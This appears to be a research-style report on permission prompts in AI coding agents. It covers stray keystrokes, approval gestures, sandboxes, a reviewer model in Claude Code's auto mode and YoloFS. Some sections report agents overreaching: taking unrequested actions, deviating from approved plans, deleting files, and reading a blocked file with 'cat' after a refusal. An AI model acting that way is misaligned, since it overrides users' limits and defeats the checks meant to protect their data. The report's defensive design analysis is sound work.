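Crush ignores only key presses during the grace period. One of its tests scrolls the mouse wheel just after the prompt opens and checks that the scroll gets through. Scrolling helps the user read a long command, but a click would also get through. The tests don't cover clicks, so they don't establish whether a click could answer the prompt.

The mouse can also interfere without a click. Factory's *Full Changelog* (2026) describes a fault in Droid, the company's coding agent. When people moved through the options in a permission prompt, the selection could jump to whichever option was under the mouse pointer, so someone trying to refuse could have ended up with approval selected. Factory fixed this in August 2026. A grace period would not have helped, because the jump could happen long after the prompt opened.

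Crush also does not start a new grace period for a permission prompt when a second dialog opens over it and then closes. Whether this can happen in normal use depends on other parts of the program. Firefox had a similar gap, which is why its install dialog restarts the countdown when it regains focus.

*perm* (2026), the permission dialog in version 0.3.0 of a terminal agent called ari, has a delay for each new request but deliberately skips it if exactly the same question reopens. This saves time for someone who has already read the question, but if the prompt reopens by itself while the person is typing elsewhere, it has no protection against stray key presses.

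Crush starts timing when it opens the prompt, which can be before the person sees it. If Crush runs on a remote computer with the 50 ms signal delay assumed earlier, a person whose key arrives at 200 ms has had only 100 ms to notice the prompt. If the program freezes for two seconds just after opening the prompt, the whole grace period can run out before the prompt appears.

### Other ways to time a prompt

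A fixed delay is the simplest alternative. Firefox has used 500 ms for its permission prompts, and the same delay for keys would prevent all the accidents in the table above, including those of average typists. It does less for people who are not looking at the screen. If a fast typist is watching the keyboard, their keystrokes would start answering the prompt after half a second, while Crush would keep ignoring them for up to a second longer.

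A tool could combine the two rules by ignoring all keys for the first 500 ms and then waiting for a short pause in the typing, up to a limit of a second or two. This would give slower typists enough time to react and still protect fast typists who have not noticed the prompt.

Factory chose a different remedy. After a Droid update of December 1, 2026, a key pressed before a tool approval prompt appeared could no longer answer it, according to Releasebot's *AI Coding Assistants Release Notes* (2026). The note doesn't explain how. Droid might empty the input buffer when it opens the prompt, or compare the time of each key press with the time the prompt appeared.

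Either method would handle keys that waited in a buffer while the program was busy. Crush's rule usually catches those keys too, because they arrive in a burst as soon as the prompt opens. But all the accidents in the table come from keys pressed after the prompt appears, so handling buffered keys alone would not prevent any of them.

A tool can also delay showing the prompt. OpenAI lists a change called "Delay approval prompts while typing" in the release notes for Codex version 0.128.0, which Willison (2026) wrote about on April 30 in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*. The change's title does not specify how long the delay lasts or how Codex decides that someone has stopped typing.

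Even before coding agents existed, people wanted prompts to wait while they were typing. In *Defer / delay password prompts while typing*, Meyer (2014) asked the developers of GNOME, a Linux desktop, to delay the password dialogs that kept taking over the keyboard. The developers closed the request as a duplicate of an older one.

The strictest version waits until the message box is empty before opening the prompt. The person can finish and send a message without interruption, and no letters go missing. The main drawback is that the agent sits idle. If someone spends three minutes writing their next request, the agent waits three minutes for an answer that might have taken five seconds. If they leave a half-written message and go to lunch, it waits until they return. Claude Code's extension has a 20-second limit for people who are partway through a Japanese or Chinese word. A similar limit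 here would prevent the long waits, but the prompt could then open in the middle of a sentence.

Waiting for an empty box also creates a new risk. The box empties when the person presses Enter to send the message, so the prompt may open just after that key press, and a second tap on Enter could then approve the action. A tool that waits therefore still needs a short grace period. It also needs to check for typing elsewhere, since the Cursor user who approved a request from the search box was not writing a message.

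Codex now handles the agent's questions without a timer. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a small indicator that shows how many questions are waiting. The person opens it when ready, and their unfinished message stays as it was. Vaughan covers questions, not permission prompts.

| Rule | Keys that can still reach the prompt | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | Any key after the delay, even in mid-sentence | Early answers have no effect |
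| Quiet period, as in Crush | Any key after a long enough pause, or after the upper limit | Repeated presses make the wait longer |
| Discarding earlier keys, as in Droid | Any key pressed after the prompt appears | Very small |
| Holding the prompt back until the message box is empty | Keys pressed just after sending a message, or while typing elsewhere | The agent stands idle |

### What people lose by waiting

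The lost time hardly matters. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day would lose at most 10 seconds to a delay of 200 ms, or 25 seconds to one of 500 ms. Most people would lose less, because reading a prompt takes longer than the delay.

Users who know a prompt is coming are the most likely to notice that it ignores their keys. A programmer who has just asked the agent to run the tests may expect the prompt and press "a" the moment it opens. A user in the JetBrains support thread *delay in popup causes keystrokes to go to editor* relied on typing ahead like this in IntelliJ, a code editor. IntelliJ used to hold keys pressed while a pop-up was loading, then enter them in the pop-up's text field. After a change, they went into the code instead, which the user called "extremely annoying".

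That user had asked for the pop-up, so the keys were clearly meant for it. A permission prompt opens because the agent needs something. A key pressed just then could be an early answer or part of a message, and the tool can't distinguish the two. It makes sense to keep early keys for a dialog that someone requested and to ignore them for one that opened by itself. Crush partly follows this distinction, but it also ignores early keys from people who were expecting the prompt.

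Someone who presses "a" and sees nothing happen can easily take it for a fault and press again. In Crush, every ignored press restarts the quiet period, so someone who taps the key every 150 ms has to wait the full 1,500 ms. When a press finally works, the person may already be making another, which goes to whatever has the focus next. Dimming the answers until the prompt is ready would at least show people that they need to wait.

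Crush also discards the keys it ignores, so the fast typist in the earlier example would lose twelve characters from their message. Antigravity users have reported losing a half-written message, and one, in *UI Bug*, expected the box to keep the text and the focus while the dialog was open.

A tool could meet most of that expectation by sending keystrokes to the message box during the grace period. Someone still typing would lose nothing, and pressing Enter to send the message would still work.

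### Has anyone measured the effect?

No maker of a coding agent appears to have published measurements of a grace period. Charm and Factory announced their changes without reporting how many stray keys reached their prompts before or after. Charm's code comments give the purpose of the two limits, but not the reason for setting them at 200 and 1,500 ms. The closest published data are Mozilla's unreliable figures from 2013 on mouse clicks in Firefox.

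Charm could collect better data fairly easily, because Crush ignores all early keys at a single point in its code. Counting the ignored "a", "s" and Enter presses would show roughly how many approvals the grace period blocked, although some would be answers from people who expected the prompt. Many approvals between 200 and 400 ms after a prompt opens would suggest that 200 ms is too short.

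## Which key, button or gesture should mean yes?

A grace period protects a prompt for a second or so. After that, the harm a stray key press can do depends on which key means yes. Cursor users have disagreed about this since at least August 2025, mostly about Enter.

### The dispute over Enter

In *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command*, several users complained that Enter no longer ran the agent's commands in Cursor 1.5.8 and later. One wrote that "the natural muscle memory is to just hit Return to confirm". Without the shortcut, they had to reach for the mouse or the arrow keys for every command.

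By contrast, the user who lost files to a checkout wrote that accepting the agent's requests "should not be enter" (*1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*). The user who approved a request by pressing Enter in the search box called the key "too global" for approvals (*ENTER for search interface conflicts with ENTER for agent approval dialog*).

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The user who relied on muscle memory wanted Enter to run a command only if they had just sent a message and had not moved the focus since. That rule would have prevented the approval from the search box. It would not have saved the lost files, because that user was typing the next message in the same box. Also requiring the box to be empty would have saved them, though neither condition stops people from approving commands by reflex.

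Another user suggested a personal setting, which would let both groups work as they like. But the people most likely to choose Enter are those who approve many commands in a row, and they are also the most likely to stop reading them.

Cursor's staff treated the misplaced focus as the fault and kept Enter as a way to approve. In 2026, Abhijith_Yatnam reported in *Enter key does not accept MCP tool call approval requests* that Enter did nothing on prompts to use outside services through MCP, a standard for connecting them to agents. Tab followed by Enter did work. This unintentionally prevented an Enter meant for a message from approving those requests. Staff considered the lack of response to Enter a gap and later wrote that Enter alone should now work.

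Until then, they suggested clicking the button or adding frequently used tools to a list of those that run without confirmation. If a stricter gesture makes saying yes tiresome, people may choose the second option and grant standing permissions instead.

People want to approve requests quickly in other programs too. The password manager 1Password asks before another program uses a stored login key. After an update, its prompt opened with the focus on a checkbox, "Approve for all applications", instead of the "Authorize" button. A user complained in *SSH prompt focus on checkbox instead of authorize button* that this slowed down even a routine download of code. Space usually ticks a focused checkbox, so a stray press could also have selected the broader permission, a risk the user did not mention.

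### What each gesture prevents

The table rates eight ways to say yes based on how each one works, since nobody appears to have compared them in an agent tool.

| Gesture | Stops in-flight input? | Stops reflex? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, with "yes" preselected | No | No | Almost none |
| Enter, with "no" preselected | Yes, if letters are inactive | Hardly | An extra key each time, and accidental refusals |
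| A single letter | No | No | The person has to know the letter |
| A key combination with no other use | Yes | No | Harder to discover |
| A click away from the message box | Yes, apart from rare stray clicks | No | The hand leaves the keyboard |
| Press-and-hold | Mostly | Partly | About a second, and some people cannot do it |
| Typing a fixed word | Almost always | Partly | A second or two |
| Typing the target's name | Yes | Mostly | A few seconds |

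Using Enter instead of y may not reduce accidental approvals, because y makes up only about 2 percent of letters in ordinary English. If one key reaches the prompt and every sixth key is a space, as assumed earlier, a stray y would approve about 1.6 of every 100 prompts that open in mid-sentence. Enter would approve about the same share if people pressed it once per 60-character message.

Enter is a worse choice than a letter for someone who is typing a message and doesn't notice the prompt. They press Enter to send the message, which approves the action unless an earlier key has already answered the prompt. A letter approves the action only if it appears in the rest of the message. A rare letter such as q would be about 20 times safer than y, but few people would guess that it means yes.

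If "no" is preselected, a stray Enter refuses the action. This usually does little harm, because the person can ask the agent to try again. Eugen describes a similar accident in *Queing the next messages cancels dialog to run the command*. They pressed Cmd+Enter to send a message and canceled a command they had wanted to approve. But preselecting "no" doesn't do much to prevent approvals made by reflex. People approve nearly every prompt, so they would soon learn to press an arrow key and Enter as a single movement.

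A key combination protects against stray keys only if it does nothing else. Eugen_Konkov reported in *CMD+ENTER confirms / approves instead of sends new message* that Cmd+Enter in an earlier version of Cursor both queued the message and approved a waiting request. Staff advised users to click the buttons until the fault was fixed. Many terminals send the same character for Ctrl+Enter as for Enter, so a terminal program would have to use a combination that the terminal can distinguish from Enter.

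If approval requires a click, a stray key press can't approve an action, but a stray double-click still can. And someone who clicks "Allow" fifty times a day can start doing it out of habit, just as they could with a key.

With press-and-hold, the program should count only a press that begins after the prompt opens. Otherwise, a person who was already holding Enter could approve the action. Many terminal programs can't distinguish a new press from one that began earlier. Where press-and-hold works, it gives the person about a second to notice what they are doing and let go.

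Typing a word is safer, but "yes" is a poor choice. Suppose the agent asks whether to keep the old file names, and a permission prompt opens just as the person begins to reply. They type "yes", press Enter and approve the permission request by mistake.

Requiring the target's name avoids this. To delete a folder called `invoices-2025`, the person has to type `invoices-2025`, which they are unlikely to do by accident. The name also differs from one prompt to the next, so they can't learn a fixed movement. They have to read at least the name, though they can still copy it without considering whether to delete the folder. At the average typing speed, typing this name and pressing Enter takes a little over three seconds.

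### What phone sign-ins can teach

Many companies ask employees to confirm each sign-in by tapping "Approve" on their phone. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how attackers with a stolen password exploit this by starting hundreds of sign-ins, each of which sends a request to the account owner's phone. The owner may eventually tap "Approve" by accident, to stop the interruptions, or because they mistake one of the requests for their own sign-in.

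Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, reports in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1 percent of users accept such a request on the first try. If an attacker had the passwords of 10,000 people and sent one request to each, about 100 would let the attacker in.

Microsoft's remedy was number matching. The sign-in screen shows a two-digit number, and the person has to type it into the phone app. If an attacker started the sign-in, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the phone's owner doesn't know what to type. Weinert reports that number matching, together with showing details such as the location of the sign-in, "eliminated" these attacks in studies of live customer environments. The post gives no counts and doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Microsoft later made number matching standard for these notifications, according to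 ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

Asking people to compare codes without typing them works much less well. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) had 65 people complete 24 sign-ins each. The sign-in screen and the phone's notification each showed a code, and participants were supposed to approve only if the two matched. The codes differed in half of the sign-ins.

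Participants approved 97 percent of the genuine requests and 49.6 percent of the mismatched ones. They took about eight seconds on average in both cases, and six-character codes worked no better than four-character ones. Only 41.5 percent of participants said they always checked the code. In an earlier study by Jubur and others, people who simply tapped to approve caught 31 percent of false requests, so showing a code may have helped somewhat.

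The lab result is far worse than Microsoft's 1 percent, probably because the lab participants had just started a sign-in and were expecting a request, while many of Microsoft's users presumably had no reason to expect one. People working with a coding agent expect requests all day, so they are more like the lab participants.

Some participants in Jubur and colleagues' study suggested typing the code, but the study did not test this. *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in Just Tap Push based Authentication* (2023) tested a related idea, in which people approved a sign-in by reproducing on their phone something shown in the browser, such as a shape or the direction of a movement. Participants rated several versions as competitive with a single tap, even though they did not know what attack the extra step prevented.

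Number matching checks whether the person approving a sign-in can see the screen where it began. This check does not carry over directly to agents, because a permission prompt normally comes from the user's own agent and appears on the user's own screen. The user would see the random number whether the request was good or bad. Having to type it would prevent approval by stray key presses, but the user could still type it without reading the command. The text to type should therefore come from the action itself, such as the name of a folder.

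Microsoft also had a problem when people signed in and approved on the same device. The notification covered the number, and people had to tap "I can't see the number" to continue. Microsoft (2025) announced that it would replace the number with a choice of "Yes" or "No" for these sign-ins. An agent tool that asks a person to type a name has to keep that name visible while they type.

Even a plain approval on a phone takes time. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analyzed the sign-ins of more than 2,500 people at a university that used Duo for phone approvals. Approving a request took 7.82 seconds on average, leaving out the slowest 5 percent, and 4.35 percent of sign-ins failed because the person did not complete this step. Survey respondents generally found Duo easy but annoying. At that speed, fifty approvals a day would take six and a half minutes. Some of that time is spent picking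 up the phone, which would not be necessary if an agent's prompt appeared on the screen the person was already using.

### Matching the effort to the harm

Tools can reserve slower gestures for the few actions that need them. One key is enough to run a test or edit a file that is easy to restore. Deleting files that have no backup, publishing a package or sending an email should require a slower gesture. If a person has to type a name as long as `invoices-2025` for two of a day's fifty prompts, the typing takes about seven seconds in total. Typing one for every prompt would take nearly three minutes and give people far more practice at copying names without thinking.

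The *Dialog (Modal) Pattern* from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, applies the same principle to the default option. If a dialog completes a hard-to-reverse step, such as deleting data or making a payment, it may be advisable to put the focus on the least destructive choice. If the dialog only continues a process, the focus can go to the button people use most.

ClaudeNotch's *Claude Code Permissions Explained (and How to Approve Faster)* (2026) describes a Mac program that also varies the gesture. It shows Claude Code's prompts at the top of the screen. A single key answers ordinary prompts, while risky commands get a red warning and require a press-and-hold confirmation. The company claims that this prevents anything destructive from being approved by accident, but offers no measurements. If an ordinary prompt takes the focus while someone is typing, a key press intended for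 something else could still answer it.

Granting a standing permission should also take more effort than approving a single action, because one slip can approve hundreds of later actions. Few tools follow this rule. In Crush, each takes a single letter, so a standing permission is just as easy to grant by accident. OpenCode does better by asking the user to confirm "Allow always", although a second press of Enter may be enough to do so.

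All of this depends on the tool recognizing dangerous actions. ClaudeNotch gives `rm -rf`, `sudo` and forced pushes as examples of commands that deserve a second look. A program can search for these, but `python3 setup.py` contains none of them and may still delete files. If the tool treated every unfamiliar script as dangerous, people would again have to type confirmations often, and they would start doing it out of habit. An easy gesture may also lead people to assume that the tool has judged the action safe.

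### Prompts that everyone can answer

Some gestures that prevent accidental approvals also make it impossible for some people to answer. W3C's accessibility rules apply to web content and do not directly cover terminal programs, but they describe needs shared by people who use terminals.

A prompt that accepts only clicks fails the most basic of these rules. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.1 Keyboard (Level A)* requires that people can do everything through a keyboard interface, except tasks such as freehand drawing. Blind people cannot aim a pointer, and some people with hand tremors find a mouse very difficult to use. Others use speech or breath-controlled devices that act as a keyboard.

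The same rule rules out functions that require "specific timings for individual keystrokes". W3C's examples are holding a key down for an extended period and pressing keys repeatedly within a short time. A prompt that requires press-and-hold or two quick presses of Y therefore needs an alternative, such as typing the target's name. Developers can easily miss this requirement. Roselli (2026), in *The 2.1.1 “specific timings” Clause*, checked ten simplified versions of the rule and found that only one mentioned timing.

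Single-letter shortcuts cause trouble for some people who control a computer by voice. Certain speech programs can turn a spoken word into a series of key presses, and each letter may then act as a command. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.4 Character Key Shortcuts (Level A)* accepts any of three remedies: people can turn the shortcut off, they can change it to include a key such as Ctrl, or it works only while its part of the screen has the focus. Agent tools should offer one of the first two, because under the third, a prompt that takes the focus unexpectedly still complies with the rule even though its shortcuts become active just when an accident is most likely.

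Time limits can also exclude people. W3C's *Timing Adjustable* notes that people with physical disabilities often need more time to react and type. If a prompt refuses the action after 30 seconds, a person who types slowly may be unable to approve anything. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* lets a designer comply by allowing people to turn the limit off, set it to at least ten times the default, or extend it after a warning that gives them at least 20 seconds to respond.

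Screen readers, which read the screen aloud for blind people, normally announce a dialog when the focus moves into it. W3C tells designers to move the focus there when the dialog opens. Leaving the focus in the message box seems to conflict directly with this advice, and people using screen readers might miss the prompt.

However, the focus can start on plain text instead of a button. W3C recommends this for dialogs with long or structured text, with the focus at the top so that people can read from the beginning. Pressing Enter on plain text does nothing, so a permission prompt designed this way could be read aloud without making Enter mean yes. Its single-letter shortcuts would also have to be inactive. Someone who was typing when the prompt appeared would still lose a few characters.

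A tool can avoid even that loss by announcing that the agent is waiting for permission without moving the focus. W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* describes short messages that a screen reader can announce this way. The person could finish their sentence, then go to the prompt with a key combination, though this adds a step to every approval.

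## When is it better to ask less often or to make actions reversible?

Asking less often leaves fewer prompts for a stray key to approve. Suppose stray keys approve two of every 100 prompts. Someone who gets 50 prompts a day would then approve one action a day by accident, but with eight prompts a day it would be about one a week. Fewer prompts also give people less practice at pressing yes without reading.

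Removing a prompt means deciding in advance whether to allow the action. If a rule allows a command, the command runs every time, including when it does harm. Removing a prompt therefore makes sense only if nearly all the actions it covers are harmless, or if something other than the person stops the harmful ones.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Rules then allow or deny the clear cases, and a person decides the rest.

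### Allow rules, plans and sandboxes

An allow rule takes little effort to write, but it specifies a command, not its effects. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 5 percent of Claude Code's terminal users allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits much the same actions. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules.

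A narrow approval rule may never apply again. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an example in which Codex wrote a long command, with its own error checks, to replace one word in a file. A rule for that exact command would be useless for later edits. Codex instead offered a rule covering `sed -i`, which can edit any file the agent can reach.

Approving a whole plan can replace dozens of prompts with one, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. But the agent may not follow the plan. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents. The most common error was that an agent carried out a different step from the one it had listed. In one case, the agent listed July 4 but selected July 9. Someone who had approved the plan and then saw no more prompts could easily miss this.

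Commands confined to a sandbox can run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox for Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. Harmful accidents would probably fall by less, because many of the remaining prompts would be requests to go outside the sandbox, where a mistaken approval can do more damage.

Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation, as Anthropic acknowledges. Badly fitting sandboxes were a factor in 41 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Some blocked ordinary tests, and the tool then offered to rerun the command without protection. Repeated such offers push people to turn the sandbox off. Other sandboxes were too loose, and agents deleted project files inside them.

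### Review by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit them within the project without review. A second model decides whether to allow most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might persuade it to allow something dangerous.

The review has two stages. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. The model reasons at length only about actions that the first pass flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' work and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

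| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

The second pass nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more bad actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

The reviewer did better on the planted commands that Anthropic's paid testers mostly approved. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent. Testers had stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so having them check everything after the reviewer would have reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through only to 110.

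These are the vendor's own figures, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, used deliberately ambiguous requests. According to Yan's summary, automated review missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. An accidental approval could presumably mislead the reviewer in the same way. Wang and colleagues argue that better models can't fully solve this problem, because some decisions depend on facts that the user never wrote down.

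When the reviewer blocks an action, it normally sends the refusal and its reason back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to continue. The person sees no prompt, so a stray key press can't approve the action. Claude Code goes back to asking the person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default.

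### Do people's own rules protect them better?

In Yan's August 2026 study of a simulated day, one group answered a prompt for every action, while a model handled some of the actions for a second group. A third group started by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Method | People | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time |
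|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 of 238 (59.7%) | 142.1 s |
| Review by a model | 44 | 10.0 | 166 of 308 (53.9%) | 120.0 s |
| The person's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 97 of 245 (39.6%) | 128.8 s |

People who wrote rules blocked the least, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead were permitted by an "allow" rule. Some people had said before the task that the agent should never take certain actions. When they later got prompts for those actions, they approved 24 of 56.

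Yan does not explain why this group approved more. Some later recruits were assigned only to the rules group, but the result was similar among people recruited before then. Participants were also setting rules for a day they had not yet seen, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

Writing the rules took about 31 seconds per person, and answering the prompts took another 98 seconds. If people could reuse their rules on a second day like the first, they would spend about 44 seconds less than people who answered every prompt. Over the single day tested, the difference in total time was too uncertain to conclude that the rules saved time.

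The model in the second group flagged all seven unrequested actions, but it passed them to people, who approved nearly half. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the tasks required. Claude Code's auto mode makes wrongly blocked actions less disruptive by letting the agent try another approach.

### What 290 reports of damaged files leave out

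*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. Automatic approval was involved in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, with six counted in both groups.

The analysis has no category for stray keys. If someone pressed Enter while typing and accidentally approved a deletion, the researchers might have recorded only the agent's mistake in proposing it. The person who reported the incident might not have known about the key press either. The count therefore can't show whether such accidents are rare, though it does show the risk of removing prompts without replacing them with another protection.

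The reports also show why it matters that an action can be undone. Where the outcome was known, 31 percent of cases were easy to repair, 29 percent took substantial effort, and 40 percent involved permanent loss of some or all of the data. People who lose files permanently are probably more likely to report it, so permanent loss may be less common among all accidents.

### A file system that holds changes back

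The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that makes an agent's changes provisional. If a command deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but keeps it on the disk. If a command edits a file, YoloFS changes a copy. The agent continues working as though the changes were real.

After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of what changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong, but it can't commit changes to the real files. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits or discards them.

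Once a command has read a secret, nobody can undo it, so by default YoloFS asks the person before a command reads their home folder. It shows which file the command is trying to read. The command waits for an answer, and if none comes in time, YoloFS denies access.

The researchers tested this with 11 commands that did hidden damage, such as a formatting script that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. It accepted the damage in the other three, including a deployment script that deleted the source folder, but the real files stayed intact until the user committed the changes.

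They also ran 112 routine file tasks.

| Tool | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

A program answered these prompts, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" wherever it could, so the test doesn't show how well people would review the changes at the end, only how often they would be interrupted. Codex needed just as few prompts because it ran commands in a sandbox first and asked only when a command had to run outside the sandbox.

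With YoloFS, a stray key has fewer chances to do harm, but one careless yes at the final commit accepts all the changes from a session. The commit should therefore require a slower gesture than an ordinary prompt. Requests to read a file also appear while a command is running, when the person may well be typing something else.

### How often should an agent stop for a check?

Zhou and colleagues treat this as a question of time. Their model, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, determines after which steps the agent should pause and ask whether its work so far is correct. These checks cover finished steps, whereas a permission prompt comes before an action.

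Checking takes time, but checking late can waste more. If ten steps each have a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 percent. A person who looks only at the end may have to search ten steps for the error, and the agent may have to redo all of them. With a check after step five, the person has at most five steps to search and the agent has at most five to redo.

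If every step is right with probability *p*, the chance that the first error comes at step *m* is

*p*<sup>*m*−1</sup>(1 − *p*)

For each possible place to pause, the model multiplies this chance by the time needed to find and correct the error and redo the affected steps, then adds the time for the check and the rest of the job. It works backward from the last step to find the pauses that give the shortest total time. In practice, *p* can differ from step to step, so an unreliable step can get its own check.

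In an experiment with 48 people and simulated agents, 39 people preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54 percent less time with them. The study did not test checking after every step, so it doesn't show how much less often a coding agent that asks dozens of times should ask.

The model also assumes that a person who confirms a step has checked it, so it treats everything up to that point as correct. After an accidental yes, a person who later noticed a problem would start looking for its cause in the wrong place.

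### Limiting the damage of one wrong yes

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Grace periods and safer keys make accidental approvals less likely, while undo, pauses and narrower permissions reduce the damage when one happens.

Many programmers already use Git to undo changes, but it doesn't save files outside the project or files it is set to ignore. An agent can also delete Git's history. In the study of 290 reports, 42 percent of the harmful incidents and demonstrated attacks reached beyond the project.

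A short pause between approval and execution would help people who notice a slip at once. The tool could show "Running in 5 seconds" and let the person cancel. Yan proposes, but did not test, a similar countdown for reversible actions, which would go ahead without a prompt unless the person stopped them. With fifty approvals a day, five-second pauses would delay the agent by just over four minutes in total. The pauses would do little for someone who has already looked away, and a person who approves by habit may ignore the countdown too.

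Expiring permissions would limit the effect of a different accident, in which a stray key grants a standing permission. If a mistaken rule for `git push` ended after an hour, it would cover only that hour's uploads, rather than every upload until someone found and removed it. But if 20 useful rules also ended every night, the person could face 20 more prompts the next day, each of them another chance for a stray key to approve something.

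Users can set Claude Code to refuse any action that would otherwise need a prompt, so that a stray key press has nothing to approve. However, a refused agent may try another way to do the same thing. Some agents in the 290 reports that could not read a file with the built-in tool printed it with the shell command `cat` instead. A refusal protects a file only if it covers every way of accessing that file.

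### Actions that nobody can take back

Restoring a file does not help if the agent has already sent a copy to a stranger. Replacing a leaked password does not undo what someone has already read with it. A sent email stays in the recipient's inbox, and deleting a public post does not remove the copies other people have made. Leaked secrets made up 17 percent of the harmful incidents and attacks in the study.

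Actions that can't be undone need protection before they run. A tool can hold an email for a few seconds after approval, but the user can't cancel it once it has been sent. It therefore makes sense to keep asking for approval of such actions, even in a tool that has removed most other prompts.

Claude Code's auto mode is stricter about sending code or secrets outside the user's environment. Anthropic designed the reviewing model never to approve this, even if the user asks for it, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.
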